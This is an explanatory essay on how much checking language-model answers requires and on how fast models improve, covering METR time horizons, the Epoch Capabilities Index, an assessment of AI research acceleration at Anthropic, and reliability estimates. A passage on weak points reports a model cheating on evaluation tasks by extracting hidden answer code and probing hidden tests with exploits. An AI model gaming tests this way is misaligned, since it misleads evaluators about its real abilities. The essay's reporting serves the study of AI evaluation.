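# How fast language models are improving, and how much checking they demand of their users

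## What checking an AI answer involves

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to a request. People now use them for letters, software, legal research, investment reports and mathematics. The text reads fluently whether or not it is right, so someone has to find out whether an answer is correct and fit for its use without simply trusting the model. This work is called verification, or checking. The verification burden is the time, skill and money it requires from the people who rely on the answers.

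The aerospace engineer Karen Feigh (2026), in *Repérer les erreurs de l’IA*, describes an executive assistant who drafts itineraries and briefing notes with AI tools, and who has met enough faults in them to set aside working time for a thorough check. An invented briefing of this kind will serve as an example. The assistant's director is meeting a company on Thursday, and the model has produced four pages about it containing thirty factual claims: the year of founding, last year's revenue, the price of an acquisition, the date on which a regulator closed an investigation. Six of the thirty are wrong, though nobody knows that yet. The error rate, meaning the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, is 20%. (That counts each claim as an output. Count whole documents instead, and this one is simply wrong.)

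She has an hour, so she skips ten claims where a mistake wouldn't embarrass anyone, such as the year of founding, and looks up the other twenty. Four of those twenty are wrong, and she recognises three. Her detection rate, the share of the wrong claims she looks up that she recognises as wrong, is 75%. Three undetected errors stay in the briefing, one that she looked up and passed and two that she never looked up. She might have caught the first with more care, but she could have caught the other two only with more time or a different choice of what to look up.

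Users fairly often decide how much to trust an AI answer by what is at stake. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland. Some described trusting the same tool fully when a mistake was harmless and less when the answer had to be right. Of those who had noticed a false answer, 58% said they recognized it by the poor quality of its content, but this doesn't help them catch a false claim that looks good.

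When the assistant lets the three wrong claims through, she over-relies on the model, meaning she accepts output she should have rejected. Underreliance is rejecting correct output, as she would do if she struck out a true revenue figure because it looked too high. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces both ideas to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation, and notes that overreliance is typically unintentional. Good results do not rule out overreliance. A user who accepts everything from an accurate system will do well, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) classes this as mere compliance, because appropriate reliance requires telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference.

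A detection rate means little without the share of correct outputs that the checker also rejects, because a checker that rejects everything detects every error. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports both figures for a small set of 38 claims, in which models had described existing papers as near matches for research questions. Independent checks found 26 of the claims wrong and 12 correct. When the models checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones, a detection rate of 81%, but also 3 of the 12 correct ones. Of the 14 claims that remained, five were wrong. The check cut the error rate from 68% to 36%, a large improvement, but the remaining list still should not be used without reading it first.

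### Four ways to check

The assistant could research the company herself and compare her findings with the briefing. This takes about as much work as the model was supposed to save, and it catches only the mistakes that she doesn't make too. If the model relied on an outdated news story, she may rely on it as well. David Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), considered this strategy for expert systems, which were programs that gave advice in fields such as medicine. He compared it to equipment reliability and described the result as a redundant system rather than a diverse one, since two parts that do the same job in the same way can fail for the same reason.

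Comparing each claim with a source is usually quicker, and the links that models attach encourage this. But a link alone is poor evidence that the source supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations, then fetched the cited pages. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited page supported only 39 to 77% of claims, depending on the model. Another model judged whether each page supported the claim, after people had reviewed a sample of its verdicts. It failed a claim whenever support was absent or uncertain, so these figures do not measure how many claims were true. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on open biomedical questions, 16% of 4,649 citations with genuine identifiers pointed to a paper that did not support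 the claim, and another 47% pointed to one that only partly supported it.

Two cases from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, show that whether a link opens is not a reliable sign of whether the claim is true. One report dated the end of a British competition inquiry into Amazon to February 2024 and cited the government's case page, which lists the closing date as 3 November. In the other case, a model gave the correct price for Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, $35 billion, but cited a page that had never existed. A reader who checked only whether the links opened would have accepted the wrong date and rejected the correct price. Even a reader who studies every cited page depends on those pages being right, and will not learn from them what the report left out.

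Some outputs can be checked mechanically. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, but it doesn't cover other inputs. A proof checker such as Lean goes through a proof in a formal language line by line and leaves no such gap, but it establishes only that the proof fits the statement as written, which may be the wrong statement. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) examined formal specifications (exact logical descriptions of what a program must do) that models had written from ordinary-language tasks. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way in about 25% of pairs on one set of tasks and 10% on another. Using two different formal languages reduced these figures to 22% and 6%. The assistant can use such checks less often. She can recompute the company's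 growth from two revenue figures in a spreadsheet, but this won't show whether the figures are true.

The remaining way to check an answer is to ask someone else or another model. One participant in the interviews for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) opened several models side by side and compared their answers. But models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap, with models that failed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time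 on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Models can more easily give the same wrong answer by chance on multiple-choice questions, which have few wrong options, than in free text. Even so, agreement among models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. Disagreement is more useful because it marks a claim worth looking up. A human colleague may well have different blind spots from the model's, but a colleague who does not know the subject can judge only how the text reads.

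People combine these methods. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) surveyed how students check a model's help with assignments. About half reported two methods, and 3% reported none. The most common method was manual reasoning, or thinking the answer through, which is a light version of redoing the work. These results are self-reported and do not show how many errors the checks caught.

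### Why some checks are cheap and others are not

Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's rule that AI that makes errors is still helpful if checking its output takes less time than doing the work oneself. Narayanan's example is a search for a product that must match a list of specifications. Finding one may take an afternoon of browsing, but checking a proposed product only requires a look at its data sheet. The interviews in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* suggest a fuller rule, that prompting, checking and repairing together must take less work than the old method.

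In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham sorts questions by how much effort they take to check. The easy ones include whether a sudoku solution is valid, whether a formal proof is sound and whether code passes a specific test. The hard ones include whether a medical paper works, whether a human-written proof is sound and whether code fulfils its specification. Proofs and code appear in both groups because the effort depends less on the kind of object than on the question someone asks about it, and on whether the answer can be found in the object itself or only in the outside world.

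A child can check a completed sudoku in a couple of minutes, using only the grid, by confirming that each row, column and box holds the digits one to nine. A careful reader can check a medical paper's arithmetic and references, but confirming that the treatment works may take the original data or another trial. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a new diet, which takes one sentence to propose and years to test. He places other tasks between the sudoku and the diet. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay.

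The assistant's briefing contains questions of both sorts. She can check the acquisition price in a minute, but when she checks whether the briefing omits anything the director needs to know, there is no clear point at which she is finished. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes the same difference in mathematics, where exhibiting a solution is enough to prove that one exists, but proving that there is none requires knowing that the search was thorough enough.

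Preparation can make a hard-to-check answer easy to check. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and a broad set of tests for a programming problem. Cook's is a certificate that accompanies a large prime number and lets anyone quickly confirm that it is prime, even though proving it took a great deal of computing. Cunningham advises users to ask a model for a means of checking along with the answer, and predicts that documents will come with machine-verified checklists. Someone has to write the key or tests and make sure they are right before they save any time. That effort is worthwhile when many answers will go through the same check, but much less so for one briefing about one company.

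### Who answers for the result

If Thursday's briefing is wrong, the director will take it up with the assistant. Woods saw a problem with this kind of arrangement. He imagined a computer consultant that gathers data through its user and then produces a solution, which the user can accept or override. The user remains responsible for the outcome and can in principle overrule the machine, but Woods argued that this authority may mean little in practice. A user who cannot tell good solutions from bad ones, and who would face serious consequences for overriding a correct one, ends up either accepting every solution or finding reasons to reject them all. Woods called this the responsibility-authority double bind. It does not arise in the same way with a human specialist, because people who refer a problem to a specialist generally hand over both the responsibility and the authority.

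Woods also asked how users would keep the expertise to recognise a bad solution once they stopped producing solutions themselves. He had little data on this, and said very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's answers.

The machine consultant Woods described was hypothetical, and language models give users more options than it did. The assistant can question the model, ask for its sources, or use its draft as a list of leads. This is close to Woods's recommendation that people treat the machine's output as evidence to weigh in making their own decisions. But it takes time, and she faces the double bind again when she has ten briefings to approve before noon.

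### What better models change

Progress in language models changes how much output people have to deal with, how long and specialised each piece is, and how often it is wrong. Some of these changes add to the work of checking, while others reduce it.

Suppose a new model cuts the assistant's error rate from 20% to 2%, so that a thirty-claim briefing contains 0.6 wrong claims on average instead of six. Suppose also that her office now orders five briefings where it used to order one, because the briefings are good. There are then 150 claims to look up, and about three of them are wrong. That is half as many errors as before, but a full check takes five times as long.

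Longer and more specialised work is also harder to check. If the briefing turns to the chemistry of the company's batteries, the assistant can no longer judge it and needs a chemist, who costs more per hour and may be busy. Greater length can also bring back errors that a better model had removed. When Onweller and colleagues let the same models make 150 searches and other tool calls for a report instead of 2, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced both, and the size of the drop may differ for them.

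A lower error rate leaves users with fewer mistakes to fix. Checking less would save them more time, but that is harder to achieve. One wrong claim among fifty looks like the other forty-nine, so finding it takes as many look-ups as finding ten would. People may also check less carefully when a tool is nearly always right, a tendency known as automation bias. The assistant can safely skip most of the look-ups only if she has good reason to believe that the 2% error rate holds for briefings like hers, and not just for the average task used to test the model.

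## Capability benchmarks and the forecasts based on them

Developers and outside researchers mostly test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or automatic scoring. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, so researchers call it saturated and write a harder one. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, an exam with questions in subjects from chemistry to law. MMLU's lead author later helped write a harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam. When the new exam came out in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4% on it, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%. Models had clearly improved, but a user can't tell from these scores what work the later model could do that the earlier one couldn't.

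Anyone planning how much of a language model's work to check needs to know roughly how fast models are improving. Since early 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure progress in a unit that stays the same across benchmarks. Many forecasts start from its results.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

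METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original collection ranged from 66 small steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

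The model then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. METR's staff, with some help from language models, look for runs in which the model got its score by cheating, and rescore them where necessary. The result is a list of tasks, each with a human time and a record of successes and failures. METR fits a logistic curve to this list, which is an S-shaped curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. One way to write it is

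*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *p* is the predicted chance of success, and β controls how steeply that chance falls. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction comes to one half whatever β is, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

A model's success rate often falls quite slowly as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points imply a slope (β) of about 0.6, which gives the model a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task. So a model can fail many tasks well short of its 50% horizon and still complete some beyond it.

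The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as the time a model can work on its own. Models typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon averages about a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average therefore overstates how well the model would do for a user whose work resembles the tasks it always failed.

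METR also doesn't count work as a long task if it is long only because it repeats. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The briefing in the previous section involves thirty separate look-ups, so it isn't a long task by this rule, however long it takes to check.

### The series and its doubling time

In January 2026 METR published new estimates based on a larger set of 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from that release. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Those for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

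| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
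| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so its current values for the first five models differ somewhat from these. The differences are small next to a rise from minutes to many hours in three years. But in the last two rows, the whole interval for Mythos lies inside the one for Opus 4.6, so these measurements can't show which of the two is better. METR now warns on its chart that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite".

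METR's estimate of how fast the horizon doubles depends on the starting year of the fit. The doubling time is 196 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to 2025, 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023, and 89 days for models released since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses a doubling time of roughly four months, close to the 131-day estimate. In one year, the horizon grows 3.6-fold if it doubles every 196 days, about sevenfold if it doubles every 131 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

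The 89-day figure is based on the shortest stretch of data, and METR's table gives no interval for it. The doubling time also depends on which tasks are used. It was 165 days since 2023 with the older set of 170 tasks, rather than 131, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. A rough calculation supports the 131-day figure. Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in three years takes just over eight doublings, or one about every 135 days. Since 16 hours is a minimum, the true pace may have been faster, but the series doesn't establish a doubling time as short as 89 days.

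METR has since tested newer models in other ways. In September, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR returned to public models on 20 November with a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

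### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To address the problem of saturated tests, the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability by finding the values that best fit the models' actual scores. Two models can then be compared even if they took different tests, provided that other models' scores link those tests.

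Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those two. Because the scale has no natural zero, only differences in points are meaningful, not ratios, so these scores don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A table by Epoch AI lists GPT-4o, from May 2024, at 128.8. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 154.0, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4.

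Epoch found that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's horizons began growing 40% faster around October of that year. It notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Since late 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Using an internal version of the index, OpenAI found a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

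In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam connects the two measures with a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon (at 80% success, though METR finds very similar trends at 50%). Fourteen points a year then equals 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure since 2023. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule itself comes from models that METR had measured. But it does suggest that by late 2026 the best models were still improving at around the pace of the previous two years, with at most a modest speed-up. METR found a far larger speed-up when it looked inside a single company.

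### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff used Anthropic's internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

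METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Some of the evidence comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training ended between July and October. A few weeks earlier Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's number is higher because it includes newer models. The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analysis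 choices, and 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two possible reasons why this last figure is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The cause is harder to establish than the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model, did not explain it. It guessed that AI use accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company. Naam thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic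 catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it, though their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI.

Outsiders can do little to settle this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used it to cut most of the evidence that METR, a well-informed outside group, had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. METR's own team did not fully agree either, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

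In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The limit to "well-specified tasks" is important for people who have to check AI output. Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to verify, and METR lists this among the reasons its estimate might overstate the real improvement. Language models may be improving twice as fast at work with a clear right answer, but that doesn't show they are improving that fast at writing strategy memos or literature reviews.

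### Forecasts, and how earlier ones turned out

The simplest forecast extends METR's line. The next table starts from 16 hours in March 2026 and applies the three doubling times. The conversions are approximate and assume a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour working year.

| Doubling time | March 2027 | March 2028 | March 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (slow) | 58 hours (1.5 weeks) | 210 hours (5 weeks) | 770 hours (4.6 months) |
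| 131 days (middle) | 110 hours (3 weeks) | 760 hours (4.6 months) | 5,250 hours (2.6 years) |
| 89 days (fast) | 275 hours (7 weeks) | 4,700 hours (2.4 years) | 81,000 hours (40 years) |

These figures are the lengths of software-like tasks that a model would complete half the time, so they don't show when AI could replace the people who do such work. The uncertain starting point matters less than the rate. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 8.5 hours, every date in the middle row moves about four months later, and if it was 55 hours, every date moves nearly eight months earlier. The last figure in the fast row should not be taken seriously, because nobody can time a person on a forty-year task and a project of that size would normally go to a team.

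People who favour the slow row doubt that the causes of the recent speed-up can last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes a scenario in which growth slows during 2026 and returns to doubling every seven months by 2027. This could happen if recent gains came from scaling up reinforcement learning, which companies probably can't keep doing at the same rate for much longer, or if the philosopher Toby Ord is right that the gains came mainly from letting models do more computation per answer.

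There are two arguments for expecting faster progress. The first, raised in a discussion on the blog of Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is that task length should eventually grow faster than any fixed doubling time implies. A model that has learned to plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks may need few new skills to work for several months. The second is that AI speeds up AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation gives less than a year until full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors. He lists things that could prevent this, including a decision by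 the companies to stop, an unexpected bottleneck, or an error in the estimates.

METR's data can't show which of these views is right. For models up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. But growth that will later level off also looks exponential at first. METR points out that if you fit a curve that levels off using only the early data, small changes in the data move the predicted ceiling enormously. The lack of a visible slowdown is therefore a reason to expect the trend to continue for a while, but much weaker evidence that it will still hold in 2029.

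Earlier forecasts have been both too high and too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". METR's measurements become unreliable at 16 hours, so it would need new tasks to tell whether her median forecast came true.

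*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, by contrast overestimated progress, at least on task length. In its fast version, as Naam reports it, models would complete software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027. Todd's estimate for the best models available in November 2026, converted from Anthropic's index, is 30 to 40 hours. After GPT-5, a participant in the discussion under *tdko's shortform*, who calls the scenario's forecast "our original timelines model", had already conceded that progress seemed slower than in the scenario, but added that the published curve was a simplification and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the original model's central path.

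The scenario's forecast for research speed looks too slow, if anything. Mowshowitz interprets METR's doubling at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario. He notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Forecasters can evidently be right that progress will be fast and still be far off on a particular measure of it.

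### Weak points in the measurements

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the other 26. Metavert counts only five tasks of 16 hours or more, so when a model reaches that range, a handful of results can move its horizon by many hours. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* quotes METR's Joel Becker on the huge interval around Opus 4.6's estimated horizon: "We're increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there."

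The people METR hires to time its tasks don't know the project beforehand, so they are slower than someone who works on it every day. METR accepts this and compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. Naam estimates that an outsider can take up to ten times as long as an expert on the project. But METR averages only successful attempts, so the recorded times will be too short if slower people tend to give up.

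Automatic scoring can make a model look better or worse than it is. METR (2026) ran its tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the model's horizon was much shorter when it counted runs with cheating as failures than when it let them stand. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Metavert describes cases of the opposite error, documented in January 2026, in which models lost marks for aiming for the score the instructions asked for.

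The tasks and their answer keys can also be wrong. When METR enlarged its collection, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed 53 others. For 13 of those 53, it revised only the human time. Most of the rest had confusing descriptions, scoring mistakes or loopholes that models could exploit. In total, METR revised or dropped 40% of a collection that its own staff had built and that forecasters had been citing for most of a year. Such careful maintenance is a good sign, but it also means that benchmarks need checking before anyone uses them to evaluate models.

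Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR responded to this criticism with a follow-up study, which found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A lawyer or a financial analyst can perhaps apply the doubling time from METR's chart to their own work, but not the number of hours.

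Naam's main objection is that researchers who need a program to score the results will pick tasks with clear-cut outcomes, and most real work isn't like that. METR largely agrees. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by an automatic test. A task that a program can score is also one that a user can check easily, so METR's horizons track progress on the work that needs the least human checking. For tasks that researchers give their companies' models in the course of their jobs, Naam estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time at a length of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

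## How reliable models are in tests and in real work

A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% time horizon, so users can't safely use its work on them without checking it. If it attempts ten such tasks, the chance that all ten results are correct is about one in a thousand. That chance rises to 11% if the model succeeds 80% of the time, and to 90% if it succeeds 99% of the time. Users who hope to check less therefore need to know how long tasks can be while failures remain rare, and that length can be a small fraction of the 50% horizon.

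A user needs some idea of which tasks a model will fail, as well as how often it fails. Suppose two models each complete eight tasks out of ten. One fails only on tasks that involve a spreadsheet, so its user can do those tasks herself and look quickly over the rest. The other fails at random, so its user has to check all ten.

### Horizons at 80% success and above

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 set a record with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success. Its horizon at 80% success was 27 minutes, which The Decoder noted was about the same as for older models. GPT-5, released three months earlier, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to METR results that the forum user tdko posted. The 50% horizon more than doubled between these two models, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes.

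After METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, some commentators worried that the model had "broken" the chart. In May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% threshold does not address reliable performance at all, and that METR's tasks would still be hard enough to test the best models if the required success rate were 80% or 95%. He is right that the 50% horizon doesn't measure reliability, but the 80% horizon has risen too. Naam puts it at four hours for Mythos, up from 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 less than half a year earlier, though some of the rise may come from changes METR made to its tasks in between.

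Marcus also complained that there are no data for success rates of 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would be much more sensitive to choices of method and to faulty tasks. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than 1% of the time at a given length, a tester needs about 300 tasks of that length without a failure, and METR has only 228 tasks of all lengths. If three of the 300 tasks had a wrong answer key, a perfect model would score only 99%.

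METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%, because the trends at these two rates are very similar over the whole series. That may well be true, but users would still need to know how long the horizons at higher success rates are today.

### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to estimate the missing number in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a model runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. A task twice as long then means getting through the same risk twice. If the model succeeds half the time at its 50% horizon, *T*50, it succeeds a quarter of the time at twice that length and an eighth of the time at three times. For a task of length *t*, the chance of success is

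*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*50)

which has the same form as the law of radioactive decay. Setting *S* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives *T*50 × log₂(1/0.8), so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For 99% success the fraction is 0.0145, or about one seventieth.

Ord's model has some intuitive support. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that language models succeeded almost every time on the shortest tasks and seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. If each step carries a small risk of failure, long tasks will fail more often even when no single step is hard. The next table compares Ord's prediction with METR's results on the older set of tasks.

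| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

For short tasks, the prediction is too optimistic each time, and for Opus 4.5 it is more than three times too high. For long tasks, it is too pessimistic about Opus 4.5, giving the model a 32% chance of completing an eight-hour task, while METR's fitted curve gives 43%.

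A likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every two-hour task, all six of METR's attempts would have the same result on about 3% of tasks. In fact, this happened on about two thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon. Ord's formula may still describe a single task or a group of similar ones. But when easy and hard tasks are mixed, the average success rate drops quickly at first, as the model fails the hard ones, and then slowly, because the model can do most of the tasks that remain.

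This helps a user only if she can tell the groups of tasks apart beforehand, and she can't do that from their length. Running the model again doesn't help much either. The results will differ on tasks the model only sometimes gets right, which warns her, but she may see the same failure every time on tasks it always gets wrong.

The two curves also give very different 99% horizons for Opus 4.5. Ord's formula gives about four minutes, while METR's S-shaped curve, extended from the 50% and 80% points, gives about seven seconds. Neither figure is a measurement, and the gap between them illustrates why METR declines to publish a 99% horizon.

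### Factual errors

Many of the requests people make of language models are factual questions rather than long tasks. A model that doesn't know the answer often gives a plausible false one instead of saying so, which researchers call a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace part of the problem to how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so developers who train and select models for high scores end up with models that guess.

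One proposed remedy for guessing is to announce a confidence threshold, *c*, then give one point for a right answer, zero for declining to answer, and subtract *c*/(1 − *c*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its confidence is above the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure gains 0.2.

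Results that OpenAI published alongside the paper show how much this matters to people who check a model's answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini would rank slightly higher on accuracy, even though it made nearly three times as many errors. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got 24% right and GPT-5-thinking-mini got 46% right. Both models are old now, but accuracy scores still don't distinguish wrong answers from questions a model declined to answer.

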